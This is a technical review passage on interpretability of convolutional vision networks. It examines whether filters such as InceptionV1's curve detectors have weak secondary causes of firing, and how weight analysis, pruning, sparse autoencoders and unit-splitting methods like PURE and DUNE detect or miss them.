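Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, asked people to name what they saw instead of using a fixed vocabulary. For each filter in an object-detection AlexNet, observers looked at the ten images of each object class that activated the filter most, with the active regions highlighted. They judged whether the regions consistently covered the same thing and, if so, named it.

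Averaged across classes, 7 per cent of the filters matched a part of the object, such as a horse's hoof, and about 10 per cent matched something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. The observers found nothing consistent for most filters.

These figures are much lower than the 69 per cent that Mu and Andreas found, partly because the selection was different. A filter that fires strongly for wheels may fire only weakly for cows, but observers still saw the ten cows that activated it most. The count therefore included some weak responses to objects outside a filter's main subject, and most of these probably had no pattern a person could name. If a typical filter had a clear second function for several other classes, more of these sets should have looked consistent.

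Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also measured how well filters worked as part detectors, using every local peak in a filter's grid, however weak. They allowed combinations of filters and trained a model to adjust the location and size of each detection. The best combinations found more than half of the examples for 71 of 105 parts, but only 34 parts passed a test that also penalized false alarms. Many filters that respond to a part therefore respond to other things as well.

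The adjustment was necessary because receptive fields in the last convolutional layer cover most of an object. Without it, the average precision of the best single filter for each part fell from 19.0 to 6.1 per cent. A filter may respond reliably to a cat's ear while its receptive field covers the entire cat, which makes it difficult to tell whether the filter is responding to the ear or to its surroundings.

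Observers were more likely to match a filter to a part of the object if it mattered most for recognition. About nine filters were largely responsible for recognizing each class, and observers matched 40 per cent of these to a part, compared with 7 per cent of all filters.

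## What the weights show about a second cause of firing

Photographs and drawings reveal a second pattern only if someone includes it among the test images. A filter's weights limit which patterns can fire it, whether or not anyone has tested them. Combined with the previous layer's activations, the weights also show whether a weak activation comes from the same inputs as a strong one.

### Searching the weights

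A filter has one small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each input channel. Its pre-activation is the bias plus one contribution per channel:

z = bias + Σₖ cₖ, where cₖ = Σ w(i, j, k) · h(x + i, y + j, k)

The second sum runs over the positions i and j in the window, so cₖ is the total attribution of channel k. A search for a second cause of firing has four steps:

1. Rank the input channels by the norm of their kernels, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
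2. Look at where the positive and negative weights lie in each of the largest kernels.
3. Group the channels that detect similar things.
4. Work out whether any group can overcome the bias without the dominant group.

*Visualizing Weights* covers the first three steps, labeling each input channel with an optimized image. A variation combines all the weights at one position in the filter's window and draws what they jointly respond to. For a car filter, the drawings show car windows above wheels. *Visualizing Weights* says this variation fails when one position responds to several very different things. A filter with a second cause of firing may have such positions.

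The fourth step needs an upper limit on what a group can contribute:

limit = Σ max(0, w) · H

The sum runs over the group's weights, and H is the highest activation each input reaches. If the bias plus this limit is zero or less, the group cannot fire the filter alone. If the total is positive, the group may be able to, provided some image excites enough of those inputs at once. The groups outside the dominant one also need to be tested together, since two of them may jointly overcome a bias that neither can overcome alone.

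In the toy filter, the limits are 4.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so B passes this test with a bias of −0.5 but not with −1.5. Examining the weights therefore answers a question that feature visualization left open.

The search becomes harder if B arrives through many small weights. Suppose A uses four channels with weights of 0.25, on inputs that can reach 4, and B uses forty channels with weights of 0.03, on inputs that can reach 1. The limits are still 4.0 and 1.2. With a bias of −0.5, a researcher working down the ranking would find the following:

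| Channels inspected | B channels among them | Most they can contribute | Enough to fire the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 6 | 0.18 | No |
| 20 | 16 | 0.48 | No |
| 21 | 17 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 44 | 40 | 1.20 | Yes |

The four largest weights make up 87 per cent of the sum of squared weights, but a researcher who examined only these would miss B. Ranking by norm also ignores the strength of the inputs. A weight of 0.03 contributes 3.0 if its input reaches 100, so it is safer to multiply each kernel by its input's highest activation before ranking.

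### Comparing the inputs behind weak and strong activations

The limit shows what could fire a filter, while attribution identifies the inputs that fired it on a particular image. If a weak activation is a graded response, its positive attribution should come from inputs that also contribute to strong activations, but if it has a separate cause, much of that attribution should come from other inputs.

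Two measures of this overlap can give very different answers. One is the share of the weak image's positive attribution that comes from inputs used by strong images. The other is the cosine similarity between the two lists of channel attributions, which Hesse and colleagues used to compare clocks with cauliflowers. For the version of the toy filter with 44 channels, comparing three weak or moderate images with a clear A gives:

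| Image | From A's inputs | From B's inputs | Share from A's inputs | Cosine similarity to a clear A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint A | 1.2 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| B alone | 0 | 1.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Faint A with B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% | 0.95 |

In the last row, B supplies half the positive attribution but barely changes the cosine similarity. The cosine depends on squared values, so forty contributions of 0.03 count for much less than four of 0.3.

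The cosine can also make a graded response look as if it has a separate cause. In the five-piece model of a curve detector, a straight edge matched three pieces and the preferred curve matched all five. Their cosine similarity is only 3 / √(3 · 5) = 0.77, even though every input behind the edge response also contributes to the curve response. The share is therefore the better measure for this question.

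Even a share of zero would not prove that a filter has two subjects, because the pure dog-head detector also has separate inputs for its two cases. So the researcher still has to find out what the inputs detect.

The attribution drawings for 3b:379 allowed a similar comparison by eye. A table of shares for the "unrelated" photographs would be less open to interpretation. It would also separate excitation from inhibition, which the drawings combined by using absolute values.

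### The weights into curve detectors

Olah and colleagues applied this kind of reading to the curve detectors in mixed3b. Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the previous layer. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are strongly positive along the curve and zero or slightly negative around it. The later filter therefore responds to smaller pieces of curve that run in the right direction at each point along the curve.

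Early detectors for curves in the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the same path. This explains why curves in the wrong orientation produced the most negative pre-activations of 3b:379. When an early detector's orientation is close but not identical to that of 3b:379, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve it matches better.

The weights also rotate with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next, which could help distinguish meaningful small weights from accidental ones. If a small weight reappears in the other curve detectors, with its position and its input's orientation rotated to match, it is probably part of how the family works. A small weight without counterparts is more likely to be an interference weight or another accident of training.

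Olah and colleagues found nothing in the weights that suggested a "second alternative cause of firing", though they said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. The finding is good evidence that no large group of inputs, such as those for fur or colour, could fire a curve detector by itself. It is weaker evidence against a cause spread over hundreds of connections.

How much such connections could add depends on whether one pattern excites mostly those with positive weights. Suppose 6,000 of the 6,400 weights into a filter have a size of 0.01, half positive and half negative, and each input is either 0 or 1. If a pattern excites all 6,000 inputs, the positive and negative contributions cancel. If it excites a random half, the total will typically be within about 0.4 of zero. But a pattern that excited only the 3,000 inputs with positive weights would contribute 3,000 × 0.01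 = 30.

A real pattern would fall somewhere between these cases. Most patterns should have little effect through the small weights, but training may have aligned some of the weights with a particular pattern. *Visualizing Weights* also raises this possibility, noting that polysemantic filters suggest the small weights could hold an important and subtle part of the explanation.

The outgoing weights provide further evidence. Olah and colleagues found that the filters that use curve detectors mostly detect things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and use the curve detectors in the expected way. If a second pattern had an important function, we might expect some later filter to combine curve detectors with inputs for that pattern. Nobody seems to have ruled out such a filter among the smaller outgoing weights.

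### Causes that cancel when weights are multiplied

The 6,400 multiplied weights leave out the bottleneck's ReLU, which can hide a strong cause of firing as well as a weak one.

*Visualizing Weights* gives an example from a boundary detector, filter 3b:345. Its inputs include filters that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes as reacting to transitions from high to low spatial frequency, such as the change from a detailed object to a blurred background. The boundary detector accepts input both from those that respond when the fine detail is on the left and from those that respond when it is on the right.

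Let l and r be the amount of fine detail on the left and right. A simplified version of the circuit is

left detector = max(0, l − r)

right detector = max(0, r − l)

boundary detector = left detector + right detector

If we ignore the two ReLUs, the boundary detector becomes (l − r) + (r − l), which is always zero.

| Fine detail | Left detector | Right detector | Boundary detector | Prediction without the ReLUs |
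|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only (l = 1, r = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right only (l = 0, r = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both sides (l = 1, r = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine detail can fire the boundary detector in two ways, but a researcher who looked only at the multiplied weights would conclude that it has no effect. In the real network, this cancellation appears when researchers multiply weights across two full layers. It could also happen inside a bottleneck, whose filters have their own ReLUs. The multiplied weights into 3b:379 may therefore omit a second cause, although nothing suggests that they do.

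*Visualizing Weights* suggests three ways to check. A researcher can find the largest possible gradient of one filter with respect to another, calculate the gradient on a particular image, or collect gradients from many images and look for a few recurring cases. On a particular image, each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or blocks it, so the gradient describes the active connections. The gradient of the boundary detector is 1 with respect to l and −1 with respect to r when the fine detail is on the left, and the signs reverse when it is on the right.

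The gradient of a weak 3b:379 activation with respect to mixed3a would take the bottleneck's ReLU into account. Multiplying this gradient by the activations in mixed3a would give a more accurate attribution than using the fixed product of the weights.

### Sorting weights into components

Grouping hundreds of channels by hand is slow, so researchers also use matrix factorization, which approximates a table of weights as a sum of a few simpler tables. *Visualizing Weights* uses non-negative matrix factorization, in which the components have no negative entries. Two components, one for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, account for much of the connection from conv2d2 to six high-low frequency detectors. The largest filter weights in the high-frequency component are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55.

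The components do not always separate causes. When researchers apply a basic version of the method to a boundary detector, one component contains both kinds of high-low detector. Each component also mixes several filters, so it no longer corresponds to a quantity that passes through a single ReLU.

Singular value decomposition is another way to factorize the weights. Arrange a filter's weights in a matrix W, with one row for each position in the window and one column for each input channel. The decomposition is

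W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a spatial layout, each v is a mixture of channels, and σ is the size of the component. The components are perpendicular to one another, and a component's share of the squared weights is its σ² divided by the sum of all the σ² values.

Singular value decomposition can miss a second cause that is small or that has the same spatial layout as the first. If all of the toy filter's weights for A are at one position and all those for B are at another, the decomposition returns one component for A (σ = 0.50) and one for B (σ = 0.19). A's component accounts for 87 per cent of the sum of the squared weights, so a researcher who kept only enough components to reach 85 per cent would discard B. If the weights for A and B are all at the same position, W has only one non-zero row and the decomposition returns a single component containing both.

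The weights are easier to read in networks with depthwise convolutions. A depthwise filter processes one input channel, and a layer of 1×1 filters then combines the channels. A 7×7 depthwise filter has only 49 weights, so they all fit in one picture. Babaiee and colleagues reported in 2024 and 2025 that most depthwise filters fall into a few standard shapes.

One standard shape can still respond to several arrangements of its input. Take a 3×3 kernel with 8 at the centre and −1 in the other eight positions:

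| Input, with each active position at 1 | Response |
|---|---|
| A single spot at the centre | 8 |
| A line through the centre | 6 |
| An edge that fills two of the three columns, including the centre | 3 |
| A uniform area | 0 |

The weaker responses to lines and edges come from the same nine weights as the response to a spot, so they are graded responses. A depthwise filter cannot combine a car channel with a dog channel, because it takes only one channel as input. If it responds to both cars and dogs, its input channel must already respond to both. Otherwise, the mixing happens in the 1×1 filters and cannot be detected from the shapes of the depthwise filters.

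### Curve filters built by hand

If researchers understand how a filter works, they should be able to rebuild it. Olah and colleagues describe a version of the curve detectors for which a researcher set every weight by hand, without copying from the trained network. This circuit combines simple edge filters into lines, lines into early curves, and then both into full curve detectors. It has about 50,000 parameters.

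Its filters responded much like the originals to drawn curves across the range of radii and orientations in *Curve Circuits*. They were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The resemblance shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce similar tuning, so a second mechanism isn't needed to explain the original filters' response to curves of various radii.

The match cannot rule out a second cause that drawn curves never trigger. In the toy filter, compare the original with a copy that lacks B:

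original: z = 1.0a + 0.3b − 0.5

copy: z = 1.0a − 0.5

If none of the drawings contains B, the two filters give the same output on every drawing. On a photograph of B alone, the original gives 0.7 and the copy gives 0. Testing more drawings of A without B would never reveal this difference.

The hand-built version handles colour and texture less well, which also suggests that the trained filters use connections it lacks. These connections may only help the filters recognize curves on varied surfaces, but they could also let a texture make a curve detector fire weakly when no curve is present. The comparison on drawn curves would not distinguish these possibilities.

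A better test for a second cause would be to run both versions of the filter on photographs and collect the images that fire only the trained one. Many of these images would probably contain curves on surfaces that the hand-built version handles badly. If close inspection found no curve in a large group of them, attribution would show whether the trained filter's response to that group depended on inputs missing from the hand-built circuit.

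### Pruning a network down to one filter

Building a circuit by hand is laborious, so *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) automates the search for the connections a filter needs. The method removes as many kernels as possible from a trained network while keeping one filter's responses close to the original. It does not retrain the remaining weights, so whatever the smaller circuit computes was already present in the network.

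Trying every combination of kernels would be impossible, so they gave each kernel a score that estimates how much the filter's response would change without it. The score that worked best in some of their tests was

score = average of |a · ∂f/∂a|

Here, a is the kernel's output at one position and f is the response to preserve. The researchers average over positions and add up the scores from different images. For kernels that feed directly into the filter at one position, ∂f/∂a is 1, so the score depends only on the size of the kernel's attribution there. The gradient extends the score to kernels in earlier layers.

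Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 filters in each of several networks, including AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Ranking weights by the three gradient-based scores preserved the filters' responses better than ranking them by size. A large weight in an early layer may have little effect on the chosen filter if its output reaches that filter only through a small weight. This is another reason to be cautious about searches that begin with the largest weights.

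They then pruned an AlexNet separately for each of the 896 filters in its last three convolutional layers, after training it further with a penalty favouring small weights. With about half of the relevant kernels kept, every filter's responses still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. As the circuits shrank further, some filters' responses changed quickly while others hardly changed. For the third-layer filter conv3:56, a circuit with 13 of the original 12,864 kernels still gave highly correlated responses. This circuit mainly detected a magenta dot in the middle right of the receptive field, although the filter's optimized image suggested something far more complex.

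This AlexNet was easier to prune than an ordinary one, and the penalty lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 56.6 to 53.0 per cent, so the exact circuit sizes may not apply to networks trained in the usual way.

A pruned circuit can also lose a second cause of firing and still correlate highly with the original filter. Suppose the toy filter's pattern A appears at full strength at 1 per cent of positions and pattern B at 0.2 per cent, never together. The pre-activations of a pruned circuit that does not respond to B have a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones, even though B causes one in six of the original filter's firings. A researcher who wants to preserve a weak secondary response would have to measure it separately.

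### Separating two patterns into two circuits

The score depends on the images, so researchers can use the same method to look for the kernels behind different responses of one filter. Hamblin and colleagues first searched for filters whose 300 most strongly activating image patches formed separate clusters in the whole layer's activations. One of these filters, conv5:9 in the specially trained AlexNet, responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

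They pruned one circuit to preserve the responses to terriers and another to preserve the responses to metal cylinders. They reduced each circuit in 70 steps, from 50 per cent of the relevant kernels to 0.5 per cent. As the circuits shrank, each lost the other category's response well before its own. If the two responses depended on a shared feature, each circuit should have preserved both. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer, where filters detect edges and other simple patterns, but diverged in later layers.

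As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the two categories and split the patches into random halves. The circuits for the two halves overlapped heavily, and each preserved the filter's responses to the other half. The separation in the main experiment therefore came from the categories rather than from pruning on different images. The researchers found a similar separation for conv5:161, which responds to monkey faces and written text.

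Each of these filters has two causes of firing, which depend on largely distinct computations. But the search for these causes used each filter's strongest activations, so the experiment does not show how often a filter has a weak second cause.

Separate circuits can also occur in a filter with a single subject. Filter conv4:53 appears to detect concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew 90-degree arcs with different radii and rotations, then pruned the network to preserve the filter's response to one arc. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other radii at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. They also extracted a circuit for an arc at a different rotation. Of all the kernels in the two circuits, fewer than a tenth were in both.

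Calling this filter polysemantic would be odd, since the arcs are different parts of a circle. Separate computations can contribute to one detection, as with dog heads facing left and right. The terrier and cylinder circuits are evidence of two functions only because we also have reason to think terriers and metal cylinders are unrelated.

By contrast, the same filter responded negatively to right-angled corners at every size and rotation that Hamblin and colleagues tested. A corner has the same tangents as an arc at its two ends, so it could in principle activate the filter partially. The results supported the researchers' suspicion that part of the network inhibits the filter's response to corners, which would make it selective for circles over squares. They also isolated small circuits that preserved the inhibition. In InceptionV1, however, angles weakly activate the curve detector 3b:379.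 A pattern's resemblance to the dominant one is therefore not enough to predict a graded response, because other weights may suppress it.

The same approach could test the weak activations of 3b:379. Researchers could prune one circuit to preserve the filter's response to clear curves, and another to preserve its weak response to "unrelated" photographs. If these photographs contain faint curves, the second circuit should still respond to clear ones. The clear and faint curves would need matching orientations, because the result for conv4:53 suggests that orientation alone can produce separate circuits. Circuits pruned for random halves of the weakly activating photographs would provide a control. Researchers could then look for a second cause in any kernels used only for the weakly activating photographs.

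## Whether splitting a filter into separate features removes the secondary response

Pruning can show that a filter combines two computations, but it leaves the filter as one unit. Other methods replace filters with new units that should each respond to one pattern. If this works, a filter's secondary response becomes the main response of another unit, and the filter's label no longer has to describe it.

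### How a sparse autoencoder separates patterns

A sparse autoencoder works on a whole layer instead of one filter. Its input, x, is the list of activations that the layer's filters produce at a single image position. It approximates this list as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity across the filters, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i at that position, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes each strength much as a filter computes its activation:

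fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Training adjusts the directions, weights and constants to reduce a loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the standard version:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)

Here x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalizes errors, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which favours using only a few of them at each position. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

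The penalty separates a faint pattern from the filters that carry it. If every direction has length 1, the features describing the car from the earlier example have a total strength of 4 when each of the 16 dog filters has its own feature, but only 1 when a single car feature points equally along all of them. The penalty therefore favours a separate car feature, even though no filter has cars as its dominant pattern.

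Splitting a filter into separate features works only if the other filters in the layer respond differently to the two patterns. Suppose pattern B activates the toy filter at 0.7 and activates no other filter in the layer. If a faint version of pattern A does the same, any autoencoder receives identical inputs for both patterns and cannot assign them to different features.

The penalty also removes faint patterns first. If a pattern contributes c along its own direction, the loss is lowest when the feature's strength is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a contribution of 3.5 shrinks by 6 per cent, one of 0.7 shrinks by 29 per cent, and one of 0.2 disappears. A secondary response can therefore be missing from the features and end up in the approximation error instead. Discarding this error can make the network less accurate. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced a layer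 of the image model DINOv2 with the output of several kinds of sparse autoencoder, classification accuracy usually fell, in the worst case from 84.3 to 77.6 per cent.

### What the features of InceptionV1 revealed

Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those in the background, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. A weak response in one filter could still enter the sample if other filters fired strongly at the same position.

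The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as there were filters. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the 96 filters of the 5×5 branch, which gave 768 features. Filter names contain an "n" and feature names contain an "f".

Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorize filter conv2d1/n/44. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast, and complex Gabor patterns, which are stripes of a certain orientation whose exact position matters little. One of the gradient features, conv2d1/f/196, looked relatively pure, even though conv2d1/n/44 contributed more to it than any other filter did.

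The result for mixed3b/n/376 is harder to interpret. The filter responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one in the same orientation. Both features involve a boundary, so fur may only strengthen the filter's response to one. The split shows the preference for fur, but it does not show that fur could activate the filter without a boundary.

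The new curve features, which fill gaps between the orientations of the original curve detectors, raise a similar problem. Suppose one filter responds most strongly to curves at 0 degrees and its neighbour to curves at 45 degrees, and a curve at 22.5 degrees activates both at 0.5. Describing this curve with one feature for each filter requires a total strength of 1.0. A single new feature that points equally along both filters can describe it with a strength of 0.71, and so incurs a smaller penalty.

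These features are useful because they describe curves that the layer represents but no single filter prefers. But they need not be separate detections. Fel and colleagues found that the layer encodes orientation as a continuous loop, and an autoencoder with spare features could divide that loop into almost any number of pieces. A curve filter's weak response to a neighbouring orientation would then still be a graded response, even though the autoencoder gives that orientation its own feature.

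### The double curve detector

Filter mixed3b/n/359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. Olah and colleagues had called such filters double curve detectors, and these filters seemed likely to result from superposition. When Gorton applied the autoencoder, the filter split mainly into three features: one for each curve, and a third that still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more with higher values of the penalty coefficient λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. A higher penalty should lower every activation if nothing else changes, so some of the activity must have moved from the double feature to the single ones.

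But the penalty would favour this move whether or not the network treats the two curves as separate features. Suppose a left curve activates 359 and one other filter at 1 each, while a right curve activates 359 and a different filter at 1 each. There are two ways to describe either curve exactly:

| Features available | Active features for one curve | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| One for each curve | One at 1.41 | 1.41 |
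| A double curve, plus one for each of the other filters | Two at 1.0 | 2.0 |

A larger λ makes the difference between 1.41 and 2.0 matter more, so the single-curve features should gradually become dominant. The same happens when both curves appear together, with totals of 2.83 and 4.0. The trend in Gorton's experiment therefore cannot show that later layers use the two curves separately.

The split shows that other filters in the branch distinguish the two curves. If filter 359 were the only one that responded to either curve, both would produce the same list of activations, and no value of λ could separate them. The two single-curve features are therefore real in the sense that the branch contains enough information to tell the curves apart.

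The remaining double feature might come from images, possibly including faint curves, that excite filter 359 but barely affect the other filters. Alternatively, if the two orientations are about 180 degrees apart, filter 359 may read mainly from the part of the orientation loop that repeats twice per turn. The double curve would then be a natural part of the code, but a strong enough penalty would still split it.

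A researcher could check whether filters in mixed4a apply different weights to the two single-curve features. If they do, the network probably uses the features separately. A researcher could also examine the double feature's weak activations, since Gorton compared only the maximum ones. More training runs would also help, because autoencoders can find different features each time. When Bağcı and colleagues trained this basic type of autoencoder on DINOv2 from three random starts, the best-matched features had an average similarity of only 13 per cent. That figure may be unusually low because their autoencoder approximated the layer poorly. Gorton found corresponding features in all three of the autoencoders she studied.

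### Features that spread across branches

Gorton initially assumed that each feature would lie within one branch of an Inception module, because one window size should suit it best. But in an autoencoder trained later on all of mixed3b, many features seemed to be spread over several branches. The most concentrated feature had about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and some features had almost none there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so this probably affects the curve results less than others. In a preliminary experiment on mixed5b, most features were spread across branches.

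An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss part of the evidence for a faint pattern. If only four of the 16 filters that carry the car feature were in one branch, the feature's squared length in that branch would fall from 1.0 to 0.25. Adding a car feature to the autoencoder would then reduce its error by less, so the weak response might remain mixed into the dog features.

Bozoukov (2025) avoided this in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* by training the autoencoders on each whole layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. Animal features were often concentrated in the 5×5 branch but not confined to it. In mixed4d, for example, that branch typically supplied 40 to 60 per cent of an animal-part feature.

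Bozoukov's autoencoders were less suited to finding weak patterns, though. They kept only the 32 strongest features at each position instead of using a penalty. With 16 features per filter, mixed4a has 8,192 features, so 99.6 per cent are zero at any one position. He also trained only on the ten positions in each photograph with the largest activations overall, about 5 per cent of the 14×14 grid.

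### Splitting one filter by its inputs

A second approach starts from a single filter and groups its activations by the inputs that caused them. In 2024, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, applied it to filters near the end of three ResNets. For each filter, they:

1. collected the 100 images that activated it most strongly;
2. multiplied each input's activation by the derivative of the filter's output with respect to that input;
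3. divided the resulting attribution lists into two groups with K-means;
4. treated each group as a "virtual" neuron, and assigned any new image to the nearest group.

Dreyer and colleagues separated one ResNet-50 filter into a lipstick feature and a boar feature. They then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare cropped versions of the images grouped under each feature. Grouping by attribution gave more distinct groups than grouping by the activations of the filter's whole layer, which also reflect objects elsewhere in the image that are unrelated to the filter.

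K-means always returns the number of groups requested, so PURE splits every filter in two, even one that responds to only one feature. For example, it split a filter that responded to lines into two groups of lines. Judging whether a filter was polysemantic therefore also required the CLIP distances.

DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, turns the groups into units by dividing the original unit's incoming weights among new subunits. It does not fix the number of groups in advance. Each input's weight goes to the subunits for the groups where that input contributes clearly more than it does in the others. If no group stands out, all the subunits receive an equal share of the weight. DUNE also divides the bias, so the subunits' pre-activations always add up exactly to the original unit's pre-activation.

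This means DUNE can move a secondary response but cannot remove it from the total. The toy filter z = 1.0a + 0.3b − 0.5 shows how the result depends on which groups the algorithm finds. In the second row, a₁ and a₂ are two kinds of A that use separate inputs.

| Groups found | Subunits | Output for B alone, at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.0a + 0.3b − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two kinds of A | 1.0a₁ + 0.15b − 0.25 and 1.0a₂ + 0.15b − 0.25 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
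| A and B | 1.0a − 0.25 and 0.3b − 0.25 | −0.25 and 0.95 |

If the algorithm finds only A, the filter doesn't change. If it finds two kinds of A but not B, each subunit keeps half of the secondary response. A researcher who looked at the images that activate each subunit most strongly would see two clean detectors and no sign of B. The weak secondary response gets its own subunit only when the activations include enough examples of B.

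### Whether a weak pattern enters the sample

Both methods begin with a filter's top-k activations, the k strongest in a dataset, so the choice of k determines whether they can find B. Dreyer and colleagues set k to 100 images, at most 0.2 per cent of an ImageNet evaluation set. If A appears in more than 100 images, the sample contains only A, however common B is. The methods would still assign a new photograph of B to one of the two groups, and so label it as some version of A.

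Bağcı and colleagues used far larger samples. They took two random positions from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, then selected between 60,000 and 500,000 of these positions (2 to 20 per cent) for each unit of an image model. They acknowledge that a higher k covers a broader range of activation strengths, but they set k and the minimum group size largely to match the number of features in the autoencoders they were comparing with DUNE, not to reach a particular activation band.

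The effect of k depends on how common the dominant pattern is. Suppose, as before, that A occurs at 1 per cent of positions and B at 20 per cent, never together and always at full strength:

| Selection | Examples of A | Examples of B |
|---|---|---|
| PURE, 100 images | 100 | 0 |
| DUNE, 60,000 positions | 25,600 | 34,400 |
| DUNE, 400,000 positions | 25,600 | 374,400 |

DUNE would find B easily here, so a top-k method does not necessarily miss a weak pattern. But if A occurred at 20 per cent of positions, its 512,000 examples would fill even the larger sample. In a real filter, faint versions of A would also take up places in the sample. B must also be common enough to form a group, which requires at least 1,000 examples in the usual setting.

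Two tests by Bağcı and colleagues suggest that the number of positions and the minimum group size matter. They measured SIM@1, the percentage correlation between a unit's actual activations and those predicted from a single concept. It covers the unit's whole range, including weak activations. On the last layer of DINOv2, SIM@1 was 28.6 with 60,000 positions and 34.1 with 400,000. With 60,000 positions, lowering the minimum group size from 1,000 to 100 raised it to 35.6.

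Both changes probably let DUNE find patterns it had missed. They also tend to produce more subunits, which could raise the score by itself. That effect seems small, since splitting the weights at random gave a score of only 12.0 with about four subunits per unit and 13.4 with eight.

### Whether the improvement includes weak activations

SIM@1 can be compared with another measure, the C-Score, which reports how similar a unit's 100 strongest images are to one another. If splitting removed secondary responses, both should rise. They did on DINOv2, but not on ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the tests:

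| Model | Units | C-Score, strongest images | SIM@1, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| DINOv2 | DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Original | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | DUNE subunits | 32.7 | 18.5 |

The ConvNeXtV2 subunits had much more coherent top images than the original units, but a single concept predicted their full range of activations almost no better than it did for the original units. A narrow sample is probably not the explanation, because k was 500,000 for this network, the largest value in the study. DUNE shared some weights equally among the subunits, which may have kept the weak responses mixed. It also sets no activations to zero, so its subunits produce many weak ones. The best sparse autoencoder reached a SIM@1 of 33.0 on the same network, although its features reproduced only 84 per cent of the layer's variance.

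This result comes from one layer of one network. DUNE currently works only on linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, so it cannot yet split the 5×5 filters that detect curves in InceptionV1.

### Secondary responses in the new features

Like a filter, a learned feature can have a secondary response because its strength is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Gorton checked for secondary responses by sampling images from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum. The features shown in the article, one for each layer, were fairly interpretable across this range, but Gorton presents them as examples, not a systematic survey.

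Evidence from language models is less encouraging. Bağcı and colleagues gave a language model five passages, four of which activated a feature, and had it pick out the one that did not. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. When the four passages could include weak activations, the model was right 20.8 per cent of the time for DUNE subunits and 27.8 per cent for features from one of the better sparse autoencoders. When their activations had to exceed 75 per cent of the feature's maximum, the scores rose to 38.3 and 42.6 per cent. Both kinds of feature were therefore easier to recognize when weak activations were excluded.

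Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the output of an image model for ten ImageNet classes, including tench, a kind of fish. They counted any activation above zero as firing and compared the results with human labels. The best single feature matched the tench images with an F1 score of 0.45, where 1 would mean that it fired for every tench image and no others. When they required five features to fire together, the score rose to 0.77. Each feature must have fired for some other classes too, but requiring the other four to fire as well often excluded those images.

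A low score can also mean that the human label is wrong. In a language model, the feature that best covered words beginning with "b" also fired for "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues suggest that it detects a "b" near the start of a word. If so, "getBean" and "listBox" fit the same pattern as the other words. Zhang and colleagues cite Cammarata, who argued in 2026 that many apparently polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern. Cammarata's earlier work claimed that curve detectors have a single function. But the broader label did not explain all of the feature's responses. A rule that Zhang and colleagues derived for the feature scored 0.93 on held-out examples and only 0.55 on the model's full vocabulary.

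## What goes wrong when a filter is labelled by its strongest response

Researchers usually label a filter by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, and they label the learned features that might replace filters the same way. The label can describe those images accurately but leave out most of what activates the filter. This omission does more harm when later analyses rely on the label instead of examining the filter.

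### How a label takes the place of a filter

The simplest method is to look at an optimized image or a page of top images and write down what they seem to show. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, automated this with a method called Describe-and-Dissect. For each filter, the method:

1. selects the images, and crops of images, with the highest average activation;
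2. writes a caption for each one with an image-captioning model;
3. has a language model summarize what the captions share, in five candidate labels;
4. generates ten new images for each candidate and runs them through the network;
5. picks a candidate whose images activate the filter strongly and resemble the original top images.

The generated images help to identify features that appear in the top images only by coincidence. If a shark detector's top images all show blue water, "blue water" may become a candidate label, but generated images of water without sharks should activate the filter less. The method is unlikely to find a pattern that is missing from the top images, because every candidate comes from those images' captions.

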